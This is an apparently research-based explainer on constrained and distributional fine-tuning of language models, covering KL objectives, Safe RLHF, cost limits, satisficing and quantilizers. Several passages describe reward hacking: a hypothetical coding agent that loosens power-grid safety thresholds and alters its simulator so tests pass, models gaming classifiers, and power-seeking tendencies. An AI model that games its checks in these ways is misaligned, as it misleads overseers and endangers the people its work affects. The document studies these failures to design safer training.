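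3. Draw texts from a proposal model q, which starts as a copy of the reference model. Raise the log-probability of each text in proportion to π_ref · exp( λ·φ ) / q.
4. Replace q with the trained model whenever the trained model is closer to the target.

The update in the third step is called distributional policy gradient and comes from Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. If the samples come from the current model π, the direction of the update is

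E_π[ ( p(y)/π(y) − 1 ) · ∇ log π(y) ]

Reinforcement learning without a penalty gives every citing response the same reward, however common it has become. Here the factor in brackets is positive for responses the model writes too rarely and negative for those it writes too often, so a response loses its advantage when it starts to become too common. Parshakova and colleagues found that training had difficulty converging when the samples always came from the current model, so the proposal changes only occasionally.

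Khalifa and colleagues tested the procedure on a version of GPT-2 that writes short biographies, 7.4% of them about women.

| Constraints imposed together | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | about 36% |
| Science; art; business; sports | 1.5%; 10.9%; 10.9%; 19.5% | 40%; 40%; 10%; 10% | 20.1%; 31.6%; 10.2%; 11.9% |
| Art; women | 11.4%; 7.4% | 100%; 50% | 88.6%; 36.6% |
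| Science; women | 1.2%; 7.4% | 100%; 50% | 74.7%; 28.8% |

Every rate moved toward its target, but most increases fell well short. The exact solution would meet the targets, so the gap comes from errors in fitting the multipliers and in training.

Another 17 experiments used pointwise constraints, such as including a given word or sounding positive to a classifier. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty met the constraints slightly more often, but its output was less varied and its training less stable. When the constraint was a "very positive" text, the model trained this way wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in 4,418 of 10,000 samples. This repetition is more likely a failure to reach the objective's optimum than a result of the objective itself. The optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted text by the same factor, so the sentence could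 appear in 44% of the output only if it already appeared in at least 44% of the reference model's very positive texts.

Pointwise constraints are hard to meet in full without memorising examples. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on most of them. The loss on held-out texts was lowest when 56% of the model's outputs contained the word. Further training raised that share, but the model began to overfit.

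In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) applied the same objective to Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. When the model wrote children's stories about a lawyer, the lawyer was a woman in only 18% of them. The researchers required women and men to appear equally often in stories about each of several professions. Asking for this in the prompt helped but left a substantial imbalance.

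The first training loss uses penalised reinforcement learning after fitting the multipliers. It did slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance from the starting model. The second minimises the squared gap between the actual and desired rates, plus a small multiple of the KL divergence. It left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method but moved the model further from its starting point. Of six professions left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced.

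### Forward and reverse divergence

If a model could represent the target exactly, every sensible measure of distance would have the same minimum. Real models can't, so the choice of measure affects which imperfect model training finds. Khalifa and colleagues minimise forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), where p is the target and π is the trained model. This mainly penalises leaving out what the target would write. Penalised reinforcement learning instead minimises reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p), which mainly penalises writing what the target makes unlikely, the same difference as between the two standard objectives.

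For pointwise constraints, reverse KL to the exact target is unusable because it is always infinite. The target gives unacceptable responses zero probability, while a language model gives every response some probability. Reinforcement learning avoids this by using the softened target for some β above zero. As β shrinks, the softened target approaches the exact one, but raising the acceptance rate also comes to outweigh everything else in the objective.

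Dymetman shows the effect of that pressure on a model of three-token texts, where each token is 0, 1 or 2 and a text is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model generates each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when generating the last and cannot represent the target. Before training, 35% of its texts were valid. Training with penalised reward and λ = 10 led it to produce "000" 97% of the time, although there are nine valid texts. Minimising forward KL kept the variety but raised the share of valid texts to only 39%. For this model, variety and validity conflict, and the choice of divergence determines which is reduced. With a large λ, even a model that could represent the target collapsed during training.

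Changing the training divergence cannot restore variety that the target lacks. A graded reward can produce such a target because, unlike a 0-or-1 feature, it distinguishes among acceptable responses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the probability that the optimum gives to the best-scoring strategy. Suppose the reference model uses that strategy 20% of the time and its reward is 0.1 higher than any other strategy's. At β = 0.02, the optimum uses it at least 97% of the time, so a model that matched this target perfectly would still have lost most of its variety.

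The usual penalty for leaving the reference model is reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that using forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead changes the optimum. In the citation example, with β still at 0.721, this raises the citation rate from 50% to 54%. Forward KL is not always the better choice, however. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two on mathematics with a small Qwen model, and reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the output more random than mathematics requires. Direction mattered little in Smith and colleagues' story experiment, where their version of reinforcement learning uses reverse KL and still produced results close to those of Khalifa and colleagues' method.

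### Keeping correct proofs in their original proportions

The most thorough test of these choices comes from Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Their constraint is that every answer must pass an automatic check, v(y) = 1. The target is therefore the reference model with the wrong answers filtered out:

p(y) = π_ref(y) · v(y) / Z

Z is the reference model's success rate on the problem. Correct answers keep their original proportions, as the citing responses did in the 100% row of the example.

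To approach this target, they use a family of measures called alpha-divergences:

D_α( π, p ) = ( 1 − Σ π(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) )

The divergence approaches forward KL as α approaches 0 and reverse KL as α approaches 1. An example with three possible answers illustrates the effect, where the first and third are correct and equally likely under the target.

| Model's probabilities | Forward KL | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
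|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 |

Under forward KL, the best of the three is the first model, which covers both correct answers but is wrong 34% of the time. At α = 0.9 that model is the worst, because how often a model is correct matters most at that setting.

In training, each sampled answer gets a score of

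min( ( p(y)/π(y) )^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

from which the method subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same problem. Wrong answers always score −1. Suppose the model from the citation example has to cite every time, and training has brought it to write the third response 90% of the time and the fourth 2%. The target rates are 75% and 25%. At α = 0, the third response scores −0.17, and the fourth scores 10 after the cap. At α = 0.99, both score within 0.03 of zero, so training treats them almost alike and only discourages responses without a source. That is nearly the same as rewarding every correct answer equally.

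Kruszewski and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They used about 10,000 problems for training and 200 others for testing. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Entropy measures how varied the model's choice of lemmas is. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group.

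| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO made single attempts much more reliable, but the starting model did better when both had 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof all 16 times. The study's clearest result is that as α increased, precision gradually rose while coverage and the diversity of the proofs fell.

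The advantage over existing methods is less certain. Coverage at α = 0.25 is two points higher than the starting model's, a difference of four problems out of the 200 tested. Coverage fell from 86.0% at α = 0.96 to 81.5% at α = 0.97, then rose to 83.5% at α = 0.98, which suggests that chance moves individual results by several points.

The main GRPO run had no KL penalty, so its objective did not favour varied proofs over a single repeated one. Adding a strong penalty recovered nearly all of the coverage, as expected from the shared optimum. A GRPO variant that gives extra credit to unlikely proofs reached 67.7% and 86.0%, about the same as α = 0.9. These results show that developers can control diversity by changing the divergence, but not that they have to give up penalised reward to preserve diversity.

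Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on one kind of task, and that low values of α are unstable without the cap on scores. They also leave open whether diversity disappears because of the path training takes or because the model cannot represent the target. To find out, they suggest raising α gradually during training.

The right α depends on how people will use the model. Coverage matters most if a program checks 256 attempts and keeps a correct one, while an assistant that gives one unchecked answer needs precision. A low α is a poor choice for a safety constraint, since at α = 0.25 the model still failed the check on 38% of attempts.

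### When the constraints cannot be met

Some targets are impossible. For example, no distribution can have 60% of answers under 50 words and 60% over 100, because the rates add up to 120%. When a target is impossible, the multipliers keep growing during fitting and the weighted averages never reach the desired rates.

The same sign can appear when a target is possible but the sample is too small. In simulations with simple distributions, Smith and colleagues found that with more than 30 constraints, the multipliers usually had no solution, even with 100,000 samples. Their squared-gap loss needs no multipliers and removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints. But it also returns a compromise for an impossible target without warning, so designers have to compare the achieved rates with the ones they asked for.

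When the reference model almost never meets a constraint, most batches contain no example to learn from. If it meets the constraint once in 10,000 responses, for instance, 95% of batches of 512 contain none. When an example does appear, it gets a very large weight, and the model may memorise it. Developers can detect this by computing the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each response. A value near 1 means one response determines the update.

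Updating the proposal model helps, and Khalifa and colleagues found that it helped most with the rarest words. But if the reference model never produces an acceptable response, reweighting cannot create one, so developers have to fine-tune on examples first. Measuring divergence only from the fine-tuned model would leave out the change from fine-tuning, so they should also report divergence from the original model.

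### Features that miss what the designer wanted

The constraint specifies only how often responses cite a source, not whether the source is real. If the fourth response in the example cites an invented source, requiring citations in half of responses raises that response's probability from 5% to 12.5%, and requiring them in every response raises it to 25%.

If a classifier computes the feature, it is a learned reward and can be wrong in the same ways as other learned rewards. The exact target for a 0-or-1 feature offers some protection, because it never multiplies a response's probability by more than 1/a, where a is the share of the reference model's responses that the classifier accepts. Wrongly accepted responses therefore make up the same fraction of accepted responses as they did in the reference model. Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses really cite a source, and another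 0.1% fool the classifier. Under a pointwise constraint, the fakes make up 0.5% of the output. If only 0.01% really cited a source, the fakes would make up 91%. Constraints that the reference model rarely meets therefore need a far more accurate classifier than those it often meets.

This protection holds only while training stays close to the target. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a model trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty satisfied the "very positive" classifier with strings such as "beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality". The failure was subtler when Smith and colleagues trained an image model to show six kinds of wild animal equally often, with an OpenAI model as the judge. The proportions became more even, but about 8% of the images showed animals outside the category, and some blended several animals into one.

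A rising feature rate cannot reveal these faults. For pointwise constraints, a better test compares the trained model's output with responses from the reference model that pass the same filter. Those responses are exact samples from the target, so any extra repetition or strange text in the trained model's output must come from training. It also helps to read some of the filtered responses. If they are bad, the feature is wrong, and training the model to match the target more closely will reproduce the fault.

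## Maximising helpfulness within fixed safety limits

Staying as close as possible to the reference model makes an assistant no more helpful than its constraints require. Developers usually want the most helpful answers they can get while keeping harm below a limit. Constrained fine-tuning writes this as

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )  subject to  E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

where r scores helpfulness, c scores harm (the cost), and d is the limit on average harm. Refusing every request may meet the limit, but it scores badly on r, so it is the best solution only when the limit leaves nothing better.

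### Turning the limit into a price

The usual method moves the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of harm:

L(π, λ) = E[ r ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − λ · ( E[ c ] − d ), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r − λc as the reward.
2. Measure the policy's average cost and replace λ with max( 0, λ + α · (average cost − d) ), where α is a step size.

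The weight on the harm penalty rises while the policy's average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, average harm may not exceed 0.1, and there is no KL penalty.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.14 | Score at λ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.480 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.535 |

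Always giving X exceeds the harm limit, while always giving Y causes only half the harm allowed. The best policy gives X one time in seven and Y otherwise, which brings average harm to exactly 0.1 and average helpfulness to 0.657. The matching multiplier, or penalty per unit of harm, is X's extra helpfulness divided by its extra harm, 0.4/0.35, or about 1.14. With any lower fixed penalty, the highest-scoring policy always gives X, and with any higher one it always gives Y. At 1.14, X, Y and every mixture of them score the same, so the penalty alone doesn't determine that X should be given one time in seven.

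The alternating updates produce the right mixture only as an average over all steps. With α = 0.1, λ rises by 0.03 at a step where the policy gives X and falls by 0.005 at a step where it gives Y. When λ is near 1.14, training falls into a cycle of about one step with X for every six with Y. A developer who keeps only the last policy therefore gets one that always gives the same answer.

A KL penalty smooths this out. If the reference model gives X and Y equal odds and β is 0.1, the one-in-seven mixture is the only optimum at a multiplier of 1.65. Alternating updates can still be unstable in practice. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds a corrective "optimistic" step to both updates so that the last policy converges, not just the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed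 penalty. A fixed penalty can work if it applies only to the excess over the limit. In the example, any such penalty above 1.14 makes one in seven the best mixture.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They trained separate reward and cost models, and asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm independently. Annotators agreed with one another more often on helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) than on a single overall preference (62%).

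A limit needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone cannot supply. Annotators therefore also labelled each response as safe or harmful. For a pair of responses, the cost model minimises

−log σ( c(more harmful) − c(less harmful) ) − log σ( s₁ · c₁ ) − log σ( s₂ · c₂ )

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

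Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of training to Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. The share of responses that annotators called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. Each round added new annotations, and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks, so these improvements can't be attributed to the safety constraint alone.

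They also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, none gave as good a balance as the adjusted multiplier. With a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier has the same optimum, so this result is about how hard it is to find that weight and train with it. The test included weights of 2 and 5 but nothing between them.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, sets out a practical version of the multiplier update:

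ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average excess cost)

Working with the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The code estimates the average cost with a moving average over recent batches. It divides the combined loss by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not inflate the updates.

None of this guarantees that the finished model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses.

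### Limits on the average and limits on each answer

The average limit in the example permits the harmful answer X 14% of the time. A limit of 0.1 on each answer would forbid X and reduce helpfulness from 0.657 to 0.6, a reduction many developers would accept. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every response, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the safety of every possible response.

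Peng, Guo and colleagues call the resulting problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). If one response has a harm score of −10 and another has +5, the average is −2.5, so the pair meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. In one experiment, they started from a model that met the average limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training under that limit made it no safer.

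Their remedy is to penalise max(c, 0), so that very safe responses earn no credit. In the two-answer example, the excess over the limit is 0.3 for X and zero for Y. Any penalty weight above 1.33 leads to always giving Y, so the exact weight matters much less. The theory behind ordinary multipliers requires some policy that meets the limit with room to spare, which is impossible here because the average of max(c, 0) can't be negative. Peng and colleagues instead use a penalty weight that only rises, up to a cap.

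On Alpaca-7B, the cost model classified 96.08% of responses from their method as safe, compared with 90.58% for Safe RLHF. Their method also raised the helpfulness score, while Safe RLHF lowered it. GPT-4 rated only 72% and 51% of responses safe, respectively, on a largely different set of prompts. Both judges ranked their method as safer than Safe RLHF, but the cost model's figures probably overstate how safe either model is.

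A compromise is to limit the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, rank the costs of the new model's responses and those of the reference model, and compare them position by position. If Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of responses stay at or below, the requirement is

∫ w(q) · max( 0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q) ) dq ≥ κ

The weights w can emphasise the worst responses. The formula counts improvements but ignores positions where the new model is worse. Suppose the weights are equal, every reference response has a cost of 0, and the new model's responses have a cost of −12 nine times in ten and +20 otherwise. The left side is 10.8, which passes the researchers' setting of κ = 10 even though the worst tenth of responses has become much more harmful. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantees depend on such reversals disappearing,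 which they expect as training converges.

With Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 88% to 97% for the new variants. The highest-scoring variant, which put all its weight on the most harmful responses, was less helpful than Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. It chose the variant's response in 29% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 25%, and rated the rest as ties. That advantage is small given the variation between training runs.

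### A multiplier for every training example

A limit on average harm gives harm the same weight in every example, so a model can meet it by staying far inside the limit on easy examples while failing on hard ones. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own limit and multiplier.

In their safety experiment, the objective is to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model on harmless instructions, which is a form of the least-change aim. The limits apply to the probability of a refusal:

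π( refusal | x ) ≥ ε_U for every unsafe prompt

π( refusal | x ) ≤ ε_H for every safe prompt

The second limit rules out the trivial solution of refusing everything. Let vᵢ be the amount by which example i exceeds its limit, negative if there is room to spare. With ℓᵢ for the main loss on that example, training minimises the average of

ℓᵢ + a · max( 0, vᵢ + λᵢ/2a )² − λᵢ²/4a

and regularly adjusts λᵢ in proportion to max( vᵢ, −λᵢ/2a ). Examples that break their limits gain weight, while examples within their limits lose it until λᵢ reaches zero. The squared term makes this an augmented Lagrangian. Such a term would also help in the two-answer example, where a plain multiplier of 1.14 leaves all mixtures tied. Adding the square makes one in seven the single best mixture.

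Some limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because a prompt is mislabelled. A relaxed version therefore lets training exceed an example's limit by u, but adds a penalty proportional to u².

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on safety, deciding when to call a software tool, and ranking search results so that short passages come first without making the results less relevant. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

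| Measure on test examples | Fixed penalty | Average limit | Limit on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: mean violation in the worst 5% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Safety: main loss | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Tool use: mean violation in the worst 5% | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Tool use: main loss | 8.2 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Search: mean violation in the worst 5% | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Search: main loss | 33 | 42 | 8.2 |

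In the search task, neither a tighter average limit nor a larger fixed penalty removed the largest violations. In the safety task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model refused every held-out unsafe prompt but lost 5% of its win rate on ordinary instructions. With average limits, it lost 9% at the same refusal rate.

The reduction in large violations is expected, but the lower main losses are more surprising. Any model that meets a limit on every example also meets it on average, so at equal limits an exact solver could never get a higher main loss under the average limit. The advantage of the per-example limit must come from how training finds a solution, or from how well that solution carries over to new prompts.

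This method departs further from the standard objectives than Safe RLHF does, because it needs no learned cost model during training. Instead, a program reads the refusal probability directly from the model. The method still relies on labels of which prompts are unsafe, and it suits requests that call for a plain refusal better than ones that need a careful partial answer. The experiments used only small models.

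### Applying limits without retraining

Fine-tuning builds a limit into the model's weights, so changing the limit means training again. SITAlign, which *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* introduced in May 2025, instead applies limits while a frozen model writes. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a procedure that takes ten candidates for each next token, has a baseline model complete the response from each one, and scores the completions. It then samples the token z from

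π(z) ∝ π_base(z) · exp( ( Q₁(z) + λ · Q₂(z) ) / β )

where Q₁ is the expected helpfulness score and Q₂ the expected harmlessness score. The multiplier should be just large enough for expected harmlessness to reach its threshold. Finding it exactly for every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation.

The paper calls this satisficing, after Herbert Simon's idea that people often settle for options that are good enough. SITAlign applies this standard only to the secondary scores. It still maximises helpfulness, unlike agents that do not maximise at all.

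The case for a threshold comes from an experiment that scored the harmlessness of responses from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Scores ranged from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. These were ordinary samples, and the percentage could be lower among responses that meet the threshold and are then selected for helpfulness.

With the harmlessness threshold set to a 50% win-or-tie rate against the baseline, SITAlign beat a method that maximises a weighted sum of the scores by 22.3% on the win-or-tie rate for helpfulness. However, the weighted-sum method's responses were more harmless. A different weight might have made them more helpful and less harmless, so the comparison does not show that thresholds are better than weights.

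LARA, short for Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, finds one multiplier in advance and uses it for every prompt. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start from the fact that the best policy for a given λ has a known formula, so only λ remains to be found. It minimises

g(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_ref[ exp( (r − λc) / β ) ] ] + λd

The slope of g is the limit minus the best policy's average cost. That cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ that minimises g. The researchers calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To be cautious, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled datasets, which took about two more minutes, and chose a λ near the top of the resulting range. The frozen model then writes 20 responses to each new prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest r − λc.

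| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost with Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The jump in the multiplier at −4.50 is a sign that the limit is close to the best the frozen model can do. If the limit is stricter than the model can meet, developers have to loosen it or change the model.

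Separate reward and cost models rated LARA's balance of helpfulness and harm as the best among methods that don't change the model's weights, though Safe RLHF did better still. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with the multiplier λ, even when λ was zero. The researchers think this is because the judge tends to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. This is plausible, but the ratings could also be flat because λ improves the cost score more than it reduces harm. Human labels could distinguish these explanations.

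### Errors in the cost model

For a fixed λ, the methods that use learned scores still maximise a penalised reward, r − λc. The main change is that developers choose a limit on the cost c and let an algorithm find the weight λ. This helps only if the cost has meaningful units. An average of −4 on a learned scale does not correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers.

The proxy problem remains, because the limit applies to the cost model's scores rather than to true harm. Suppose the two-answer example gains a third answer, Z, with a helpfulness of 1.0 and a true harm of 0.4, which the cost model wrongly scores as 0.05. The best policy now always gives Z. Measured harm is half the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero, but true harm is four times the limit. A separate limit on each answer would not help, because Z would pass that too.

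Cost models make such errors often enough to matter. In Dai and colleagues' work, the cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test responses as safe or harmful. A fixed limit reduces optimization pressure on the cost score in one way, because training stops pushing the score down once the policy is well below the limit. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether this reduces reward hacking.

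Developers can check for the problem by taking responses from early and late in training that the cost model scores as safe and having people label them for harm. If the harmful share rises while the average cost stays within the limit, the policy is exploiting the cost model's mistakes.

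## Aiming for enough instead of the maximum

Even with a limit on harm, training can still maximise the helpfulness score, which also has errors. Some researchers therefore want to give up maximising altogether. They argue that a slightly wrong score does little damage under weak optimisation but a great deal under strong optimisation.

### When maximising a fixed score ends in catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of this claim. In their model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes but can give the agent only an approximate score, the proxy. The agent then learns exactly how its world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The score depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. (Imitation scores the actions themselves, so the theorem does not cover it.)

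They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or people's wishes is useless but harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that just falls over. The best value it can achieve, the "contemporary value", is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. An agent that knows the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary score may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best value it can achieve, the "primordial value", is close to zero in the cases they have in mind. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two values.

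To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true preferences:

bits ≥ (1/a) · [ v · log₂( v/u ) + (1 − v) · log₂( (1 − v)/(1 − u) ) ]

where v is the threshold and u is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The attainability a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits.

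The factor 1/a arises because the designer fixes the score before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose the outcomes fall into a billion sets, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will take the top-scoring outcome in that set. The designer doesn't know which set it will be, so they have to get the top outcome right in enough of the sets, which takes about 4 bits per set.

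Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. A designer can patch any one loophole after finding it, but there may be too many to list in advance.

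The amount of information a real assistant would need is much less certain. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 4 billion bits would take at least 4 billion comparisons if comparisons were the only source. But a reward model usually starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about what people want from web text. Marklund and colleagues expect the assistant to need far more information. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome would take terabytes, and that there would be millions or billions of outcomes. However, those terabytes describe a complete outcome, while the bound includes only the bits needed to pick out a safe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough.

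The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second theorem relaxes the latter assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups of equally good outcomes. This could reduce the requirement enormously if most groups contained something the agent could reach. Marklund and colleagues think it would not, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. The theorem is a good explanation of how competence could turn a harmless error into a disaster, but it doesn't establish that today's reward models contain too little information.

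Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with limited capability. The agent maximises

λ · E[ proxy score ] − KL( P ‖ P₀ )

where P is its distribution over policies and P₀ spreads probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. This is the standard penalised reward with β = 1/λ. However few bits the designer may communicate, some proxy and some λ above zero give more than the contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. This agrees with the rise and fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. The theorem does not show how to find the right λ, or how much value it would add.

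### Proxies that agree almost everywhere

Better training may not solve the problem, even if it brings the agent's values closer to people's. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine how close those values need to be. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible states, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1.0 has the right values for 75% of the states, but a strong optimiser with those values will cause a crash.

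In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, such a proxy exists unless the test of agreement requires agreement on every state. In a continuous world, no test of the kind they study rules one out, because a designer could copy the human value function and add a spike at the worst state, thin enough to stay within the permitted disagreement, however small.

An agent can produce bad results even if its objective includes the right things. A restaurant's owners may want both to serve many meals and to satisfy customers, and their agent's objective may include both goals but weight them differently than the owners would. If the agent maximizes that objective, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

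Cross and colleagues note that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The thin spike is an especially unnatural function. They still recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers.

### Satisficing

The simplest alternative to maximising is to apply satisficing to the main score itself, with a threshold t that counts as good enough:

E[ score ] ≥ t

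The weakness of aiming for enough is that the maximum also counts as enough. If the task is to bring home at least three apples, buying every apple in town satisfies it. The objective gives the agent no reason to get more than three but does not forbid it, so the result depends on how the agent chooses among the acceptable options.

A natural training loss is max(0, t − average score), where t is the threshold for "enough". Its gradient points in the same direction as ordinary reward maximisation until the average score reaches t, and then becomes zero. Training on this loss therefore amounts to maximising the reward and stopping early. This may be useful, but t must be below the point where the proxy reward stops tracking true quality, and the loss cannot be used to find that point.

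An agent that chooses at random among the acceptable options can still be harmful. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, for most utility functions, any decision rule based only on the options' expected utilities tends to favour choices that keep more outcomes within reach. This includes a satisficer that picks at random from everything above its threshold. In Pac-Man, agents that minimise average reward tend to keep Pac-Man alive at first, just as maximisers do, because death leaves so few possibilities. To avoid this tendency, a decision rule needs information beyond expected utilities, such as what people ordinarily do.

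### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed supplying that information through a base policy, such as a model of how people act. The abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Taylor's quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under the base policy.

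No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and is never negative, then

E_quantilizer[ c ] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ ( D(a)/q ) · c(a) = E_base[ c ] / q

where D(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of the action under the base policy and the quantilizer. The designer doesn't have to know what the hidden cost is, only that the base policy rarely incurs it.

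Suppose traders do nothing 40% of the time, buy an index fund 50% of the time for a profit of 5, and exploit small price differences 9.9% of the time for a profit of 8. The other 0.1% of the time, they manipulate the market, making a profit of 100 but causing hidden harm of 500.

| Policy | Chance of manipulation | Average profit | Average harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% | 3.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
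| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.2% | 5.8 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 8.9 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 17.2 | 50 | −32.8 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100 | 500 | −400 |

The harm grows by the full factor of 1/q because the harmful action has the highest score. Choosing q well requires a rough estimate of how much hidden harm the base policy does, which is hard to get when the harm is rare.

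A quantilizer is the policy that differs least from the base policy while ensuring that every action scores in the top fraction q. Its KL divergence from the base policy is −ln q, or 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. At the same divergence, the policy that maximises penalised reward manipulates the market about 43% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer. KL divergence limits only the average change, so one rare action can still become much more likely, whereas the quantilizer caps the increase in probability for every action.

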